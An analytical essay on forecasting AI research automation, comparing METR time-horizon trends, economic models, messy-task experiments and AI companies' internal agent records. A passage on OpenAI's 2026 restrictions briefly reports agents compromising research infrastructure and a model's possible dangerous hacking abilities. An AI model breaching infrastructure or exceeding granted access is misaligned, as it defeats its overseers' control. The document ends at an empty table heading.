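In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project extends METR's time-horizon trend and guesses what horizon would let an AI system replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the projection for slower growth in compute and staff, which delays this milestone, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward.

The builders also have to decide whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much progress as the last. They argue that doublings should get easier, because an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Ten doublings would raise a 40-hour horizon to about 20 years of full-time work. If the first doubling takes four months, all ten take 40 months at a constant pace, 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 64 months if each takes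 10% more. In the AI Futures Model, removing the assumption that doublings get easier delayed the predicted full automation of coding by five years under one builder's settings.

After coding, the model tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it could speed up research even if the elasticity of substitution were low and extra programmers sat idle waiting for chips. But there is very little evidence on how quickly AI systems acquire taste, and the builders acknowledge that many of the model's numbers are intuitive guesses.

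In a 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project moved most of the weight from time horizons to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The hardest question about horizons is which one, if any, would correspond to replacing every programmer. The necessary uplift is easier to guess, although uplift is much harder to measure. One of the model's builders estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19, which would take about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

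Thomas Kwa built a simpler model that does not use time horizons at all. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main equation is:

growth rate of software efficiency = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and S is software efficiency. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does 90% of tasks, people can spend ten times as long on the remaining 10%, which has the same effect as having ten times as many researchers. Each doubling of S makes further progress harder by an amount that depends on β.

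Extra labour has a fairly weak effect in this model. If α is 0.25, near the middle of Kwa's range, automating 99% of tasks multiplies effective labour by 100 but research output by only 3.2. Kwa gives labour 12% to 35% of the combined weight of the two inputs, whereas Whitfill and colleagues used 67% when they added labour to their model. If labour's weight in their equation were 25% instead of 67%, research labour would have to grow about 240-fold a year, rather than 6.7-fold, to make up for compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold.

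Kwa's model makes other deliberately cautious assumptions. In the model, AI never quite automates all research, and extra output on automated tasks cannot make up for slow progress on the rest. But the model sets the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at exactly 1, so more labour always helps. The AI Futures Model puts this elasticity at about 0.87. Kwa argues that the difference has little effect on forecasts because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. That argument is reasonable for values as close as 1 and 0.87, but it would not hold if the true elasticity were 0.5.

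### What decides between slowdown and acceleration

Even when AI and research improve each other, progress may not accelerate. In Kwa's model, once most tasks are automated, doubling software efficiency multiplies research output by about 2^(α × v), where v measures how quickly better AI automates the remaining tasks. The same doubling makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β. With compute and staff fixed, progress accelerates only if α × v is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α × v is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so progress in this model always slows unless compute or staff grows. The fast automation it forecasts therefore depends on continued growth in both.

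The AI Futures Model allows both outcomes because it adds research taste. On its median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last. The 2026 revision also accounts for developers having to train a new model before they can use most improvements, which makes very fast acceleration less likely.

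*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses METR's trend to estimate how quickly AI could take over research tasks. It assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and that long tasks become rarer in a regular way. On the main estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do, with a plausible range of 30% to 73%. At 60%, three doublings would leave about 6% of that work. The estimate is based on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose for testing, which may not resemble a researcher's usual work. The time horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for calling a task automated.

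For progress to keep accelerating, AI systems must produce more research from each chip as well as automate more tasks, because a company with a fixed number of chips would have to spread them over more kinds of work. The main estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold of 2 for sustained acceleration. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency mattered more than all other uncertainty combined. The model omits shortages of compute for training and experiments, which are central to Whitfill and colleagues' model, so 49% is probably too high.

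Cunningham and colleagues calculated the strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, faster research improves algorithms, and better algorithms improve AI. On their calibration, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI speeds them up, and they think this figure has been rising.

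A loop that stayed at about 60% of the required strength would eventually multiply the progress that comes from growing compute and staff by about 2.5. Halving the growth of compute and staff would still halve the growth of AI capabilities, as in the rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived. That rule fails only if the loop gets stronger over time or crosses the threshold. Forecasters can therefore learn more from the trend in the loop's strength than from its current value.

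An acceleration could also stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI speeds up work on only one of two processes that a model needs, so the other becomes the bottleneck. AI may be especially good at speeding up code whose performance a computer can measure, but those gains would run out unless AI also helped with the harder parts of research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies training time and the limited number of experiments as the two main obstacles, but argues that both have plausible workarounds.

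### When a research bottleneck would show in the trend

Like other compute shortages, a shortage of experimental compute would show up in the task-length trend only after it had begun to slow research, and AI labour could hide it for longer. If compute growth slowed just as AI systems began to do more of the research, the two effects could cancel out and the horizon could keep doubling every four months. A forecaster could not tell from the trend alone that progress now depended on AI speeding up its own development instead of on new chips. To find out, they would need figures that AI companies mostly do not publish, especially how much compute goes to experiments and how much research speeds up as AI improves.

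## Experiments on messy work and judgement

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose success a computer can check, and METR mostly uses such tasks to measure time horizons. AI could therefore improve more slowly at other work without affecting the time-horizon trend. Researchers have looked for this gap by rating how messy tasks are, having people review AI-written code, timing developers on their own projects, and testing models' judgement.

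### Why checkable tasks dominate training and testing

Testing a model on METR's original suite took about 1,360 attempts (170 tasks, eight attempts each), which a program scored at almost no cost. In a small side experiment, Kwa and colleagues had people grade repairs to METR's own code by hand. Contractors averaged 8 minutes per attempt, and the code's maintainers averaged 3.5. At those speeds, hand-grading a suite of that size would take 80 to 180 hours per model, and reviewing a week's worth of code would take much longer. The contractors' scores were also inconsistent, with correlations of 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for the maintainers.

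Training takes far more attempts than testing, so developers have even more reason to prefer tasks that a program can score. As a result, benchmarks tend to contain the kinds of task that training improves most. For example, *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only about six samples lasting two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A developer could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training on similar contests, whether or not it intended to, though this isn't evidence that any developer did.

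### Messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues checked whether their results depended on tidy tasks. They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical benchmark, such as irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and success criteria that the instructions only partly state. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of features is the task's messiness score. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

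Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks with a score of 2 would therefore succeed at only about 30% of equally long tasks with a score of 7. If the odds of success double each time a task's length halves, this drop is equivalent to making the tasks more than five times longer. Making up the difference would take about ten months at a four-month doubling time.

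The gap did not seem to be growing, however. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and tidier tasks. This is good evidence against a plateau on messy tasks, but growth could still differ modestly between the two groups. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 20% to 60% multiplies them by six.

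The scores may also exaggerate how much messiness matters in general, because the researchers chose features they expected to cause trouble for current models. The results provide little evidence about work as messy as a research paper, because no task came close to that level.

Transcripts of the agents' attempts suggest why messiness matters. Agents often could not tell whether their answer was right unless they had a test to run. They also tended to guess when they could have looked something up. In one task, agents knew that a file on the same computer explained the commands for an unfamiliar program, but they made up commands and opened the file only after getting an error.

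A task that is messier for people is not always harder for AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task that required finding a fact in a folder of documents, and made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and making the instructions vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose too, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. With the vaguer instructions it searched more widely. This result comes from a single task.

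### Code that passes tests but is not ready to use

METR has also compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the result as a whole is good enough to use. In 2025 it tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests on 38% of the jobs, but none of it was ready to be added to the projects. The code often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was poorly written.

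METR estimated that the agent's code that passed the tests would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole job. This code could still save time, even though it counts as a failure under holistic scoring. Without the tests, the developer would also have to work out which of the agent's attempts were worth fixing.

In a larger METR study in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. Because maintainers can also be strict or inconsistent with human work, METR showed them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR adjusted its estimate for AI code accordingly.

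The share of AI repairs that maintainers would accept also grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. METR was less confident in this result, but it is some of the most direct evidence that the gap may be widening. The maintainers judged single submissions, and the agents had no chance to get comments and revise their code, as a human contributor normally would. The study therefore does not show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

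### Trials with developers

METR's best-known experiment on real work measured whether AI saved people time. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%.

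This result is compatible with METR's time horizons. The jobs took about two hours each, but the developers knew the code well. If newcomers were 5 to 18 times slower, as they were on METR's own code, they would need 10 to 36 hours for each job. That is far beyond the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models the developers used.

METR began a follow-up with newer AI tools later in 2025. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed up developers, and that the true gain was probably larger than these results suggest. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

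Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them but does nothing for the rest. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the developer leaves three of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the other seven take 6 hours instead of 7, and the measured saving is only 14%. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so the time spent on each job was no longer a good measure of their work. METR now considers this type of trial unreliable.

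One alternative is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the work best suited to AI. But a computer can easily measure how fast a program runs, so the pilot is weak evidence about messy work. The same design would be more informative about such work with an open-ended task and expert graders.

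### METR's judgement tasks

The capability update Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 included tests closer to the judgement that research requires. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff rated whether they could use the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. Models had still improved, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and had rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar was presumably lower than METR's standard for an evaluation it would use.

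In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had probably used the same material in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. These arguments have no answer key, so the score measures only how well a model agrees with human judges. A low score could mean that the model reasons badly, or that it disagrees with the judges for good reasons.

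METR found a similar contrast when it tested individual models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

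METR directly measured a fairly narrow set of things: its staff's ratings of evaluation designs, models' agreement with human judges, and models' behaviour on a few research problems. From this and other evidence, it infers that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. The inference is plausible because several different tests support it. But there were few judgement tasks, as Faisal reports, and Matt Putz, one of the update's co-authors, expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows progress, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

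### A constant lag or a widening gap

Horizons on messy work could stay a fixed time behind those on tidy tasks, or they could grow more slowly and fall further behind. The table compares the two cases, both starting with a 40-hour horizon on tidy tasks that is 16 times as long as the horizon on messy work.

| Months from now | Tidy tasks | Messy work, constant lag (doubles every 4 months) | Messy work, widening gap (doubles every 8 months) |
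|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 8 | 160 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 16 | 640 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 2,560 hours | 160 hours | 20 hours |

A forecaster who expects a one-month horizon on tidy tasks in about 8 months would expect the same horizon on messy work in about 24 months if the lag is constant, and in about 48 months if the gap widens.

The best evidence for a constant lag is that success rates on messier and tidier tasks rose at a similar pace until May 2025. However, those results cover only moderately messy software tasks and end before much of the expansion of reinforcement learning. If developers have since put most of their extra effort into checkable tasks, the gap could have started to widen.

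Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is happening, using figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's latest growth rate. But according to Faisal, Naam finds the gap has roughly tripled since June.

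Slower progress on real work cannot explain all of that threefold increase. If METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 2.2-fold between June and October, the period Naam uses for OpenAI. Even if OpenAI's internal horizon had not grown at all, the gap would have grown only that much. Part of the increase must come from the forecasts that Naam uses for comparison, which rise faster than METR's measured trend. The gap may still be widening, but probably more slowly than Naam's comparison suggests.

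Time horizons can differ between kinds of task for reasons other than how easily success can be checked. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models' vision is poor. Success at such tasks is often easy to check, so better vision might close much of that gap even if models' judgement did not improve.

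A constant lag is a reasonable assumption for software jobs that are only somewhat messier than METR's. Slower improvement seems more likely for research judgement, because developers have fewer ways to train it. But the evidence for this is thin, and the improvement in designing evaluations is a reason not to assume that progress has stalled.

To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same messy tasks. The same experts should grade all the attempts without knowing which model produced them, because standards can drift if people grade older and newer models in different years. Researchers should also score the attempts automatically where possible, to see whether the gap between expert and automatic scores grows. In the example above, the two cases differ 1.4-fold after four months, well within the uncertainty of METR's measurements,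 and 2.8-fold after a year.

The experts would also need to estimate how long each task takes people, and task length might be a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not correlate with how often models succeeded. If length does not predict success on messy work, the time horizon is not a meaningful measure there, and researchers would do better to track the share of jobs that experts accept.

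### When weak judgement would show in the trend

Slow progress on messy work would not show up directly in a time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can score. Models could reach a one-month horizon on such tasks while people still had to choose the goals and judge the results. Adding judgement tasks to the test suite would help only if there were enough of them to measure a separate trend.

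Weak judgement could still slow the task-length trend indirectly if AI progress came to depend on AI systems doing research. Models that wrote code quickly but chose poor experiments would waste compute, and new models would improve more slowly. The trend would slow only after weak judgement had begun to hold back research, and the slowdown would look the same as one caused by a shortage of chips.

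## Records of AI agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies can see how often agents finish the work researchers give them, including messy work that benchmarks leave out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that such evidence is necessary because public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. But unlike METR's task suite, these records don't cover a set of tasks fixed in advance, and the companies decide what to publish.

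### How OpenAI measured success

The fullest records come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and OpenAI's November report with the same main title. The tasks came from researchers' everyday use of coding agents. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks by how long a person would need and to judge whether the researchers' agents had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. It also dropped any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

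The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success depended more on the type of work than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

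In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Under this definition, OpenAI can count work that a researcher had to step in to fix halfway through, so the announcement is consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks shorter than a day.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate substantially. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier is uncertain about 30, and agents succeed at 32 of the other 70. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work that has no clear test of success. If agents are worse at such work, leaving it out makes the published rate too high.

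Researchers also change what they delegate as they learn what agents are good at. Suppose success stays at 79% for monitoring and 25% for writing serving code, and these are the only two kinds of task. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 38.5% to 52%, even though the agents have not improved. Doubling success from 23% to 46% this way would require about 43 of every 100 tasks to switch from the hardest kind of work to the easiest. That would be a drastic change in seven months, so at least some of the increase probably comes from better agents.

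Delegation can also hide progress, because a researcher who trusts a new model may give it harder jobs of the same length, which lowers its success rate. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) describes a related problem in which measured speed gains look larger when people add tasks that AI does well but that were not worth doing before. METR avoided both problems in its pilot by using a fixed research task, but that design can't show what researchers choose to delegate.

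### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Ramez Naam bases the claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening on OpenAI's records and similar ones from Google. Naam estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours according to benchmarks, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

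Naam's smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, compare the companies' records with benchmark estimates for the same models rather than for the best model available. For OpenAI, 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar internal horizon. Take 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups of tasks, and draw METR's kind of logistic curve through the two success rates:

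| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the low figure seems to follow from OpenAI's data. The calculation also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly, since at this rate it would take about 19 months to double. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is not much slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months.

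The two growth rates differ because success improved faster on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figure is also much less reliable, because it comes from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones used to draw it. Naam's case for slow growth therefore depends heavily on using an 80% success rate.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam's benchmark figures are METR time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and critics have questioned whether the ECI is the right measure. METR's November results can be used to check the figures without the ECI. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. In METR's earlier measurements, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which would give Astra an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's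 33-fold ratio holds up well, but the 133-fold ratio looks too high.

Other evidence also suggests that high ECI scores overstate performance in ordinary jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two models with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A bigger problem is that the ratio may compare two different measures of human time. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take, and newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers to repair its code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might count as 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. The 6.6-hour benchmark estimate would then be about two to seven times as long, instead of 33 times.

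Some tasks may also be impossible for any agent, for instance because the instructions omit something essential or the agent can't access the necessary files. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but nobody does this for everyday work. The table shows how impossible tasks would affect an agent that otherwise has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and whose odds of success double each time the task length halves.

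| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 18% | 5.1 hours | 12 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | None |

If 18% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls tenfold, while the 50% horizon falls by about a third. A constant share of impossible tasks would not slow the growth of either horizon. But if the share rose from 17% to 18%, the 80% horizon would fall from 18 minutes to 12, so a small change in what researchers delegate could offset months of measured progress.

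It is also possible that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude models were leading 26% of AI research and development at the company by August, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate can't be converted into a time horizon. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude itself made some of the ratings. The similar results for OpenAI and Google at least make it less likely that Naam's ratio is peculiar to one company.

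Naam is probably right that agents are much less reliable in everyday research than benchmarks suggest. The size of the gap is very uncertain, because unclear units of human time and a modest share of impossible tasks could each explain much of it. Forecasters would learn more by tracking the 50% horizon in the same company's records over several years, with the same classifier and a stable mix of tasks.

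### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Agents that often fail when left alone can still speed up research, because people can run several at once and step in when needed. METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

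METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which means AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

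The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

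In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump in capability followed by growth at the old rate could explain the capabilities of the public models alone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) Including newer, unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

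Readers can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, but outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or what it found. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

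Anthropic's private estimate was also closer to METR's than its public statement suggested. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, although Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

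If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

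Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments keeps growing at its old rate, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, which implies 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace might now take about ten times as much labour.

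Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about a fivefold speed-up in labour, and that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eightfold. Anthropic had suggested that it would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff then reported, or about 40-fold. The estimates differ largely because it is unclear how much extra labour helps when compute for experiments is limited, which is also the main uncertainty in the economic models.

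Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, which fits Cotra's estimate. This is weak support, since developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. OpenAI's survey of 101 people suggests a smaller gain there. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using leading agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. Respondents may have been reluctant to imagine losing more colleagues, and Anthropic may get more out of its agents, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 is still large.

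METR's finding and Naam's can be reconciled because METR measured acceleration on well-specified tasks, where models do best, while Naam's figures come from everyday work. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks but less than twice as fast at the work researchers find hardest to delegate.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted its Astra models

OpenAI had to restrict some of its own research in the summer of 2026, which gave an unusual view of what was limiting the company. On 20 July, it shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

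On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total:

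| Share of the original total | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100.0 | 97.7 |

Within a week, researchers had found other uses for nearly all of the available chips. If the main limit had been ideas or people to run experiments, more chips would probably have sat idle. OpenAI concludes that compute remains valuable and flexible when the company restricts one use of it. In July, by contrast, the restrictions affected the infrastructure itself, so teams couldn't move their experiments elsewhere, and extra chips would not have helped.

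This evidence is suggestive but limited. A company that has already paid for its chips will usually find something to run on them, and OpenAI did not report how useful the replacement experiments were. The starting point was also unusual, because most of the Astra runs between 20 July and 6 August were tests of the new safety and security measures. The shift shows that OpenAI can reassign computing power quickly, but we can't tell from it how much research progress the company lost.

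### Compute, human attention and planning as the next limits

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. Agents compete with experiments for this compute. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. If usage kept quadrupling every two months, it would reach about $150,000 a day in April 2027. Part of the increase comes from switching to more expensive models, as EconoTimes notes, so spending is growing faster than the amount of work agents do.

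OpenAI's survey also provides a very rough comparison of the value of compute and staff. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 1, these two losses reduce output equally when compute has a weight of about 59% and labour about 41%. That labour weight is between the 12% to 35% in Kwa's model and the 67% that Whitfill and colleagues tested. The answers are hypothetical, but few other figures come from people who have had to divide up these resources.

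Human attention may limit the use of agents before compute does. By October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays, according to The Rundown AI. If each agent needed ten minutes of attention for every two hours it ran, a researcher would spend almost four hours a day supervising. Supervising twice as many agents would take nearly the whole workday, unless each agent needed less help.

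Fortune (2026) reported that in September a few OpenAI users were comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly. By November, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. Agents save people's attention in some ways. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours because agents can solve the problems people used to bring.

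Planning is still mostly human work. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, high-level planning made up a minimal share in August, although use had grown in every category since January. That share is not strong evidence by itself, since a decision that shapes months of work may take only a paragraph to write. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised agents' judgement, and people still decided which results to pursue.

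There are early signs that people are losing their advantage in ideas. Interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

METR's agents work alone on ready-made tasks, so a shortage of human attention, like weak judgement, would not affect METR's task-length trend until it held back the development of new models. Company records could reveal the shortage earlier. For example, they might show that agents kept getting better at completing tasks without help, but researchers stopped increasing the number of agents they ran even though computing power was available.

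## Forecasts compared with what happened

Most forecasts made since 2022 that gave specific dates underestimated AI progress, including many that extrapolated a trend. Forecasts that named a particular limit on progress have been less accurate so far, but the most carefully argued ones are about 2028 and later, so nobody can score them yet.

### Forecasts precise enough to score

The table leaves out forecasts that lack a number or a date, because they can't be checked. For example, Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* predicts that human-level AI will take "decades", not "years", and only the arrival of human-level AI could prove that wrong.

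Many of the outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts, including some by superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events). Several of these forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The benchmark scores for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard maths problems, OSWorld of simple computer tasks, and Cybench of hacking challenges.

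| Date | Author | Basis | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
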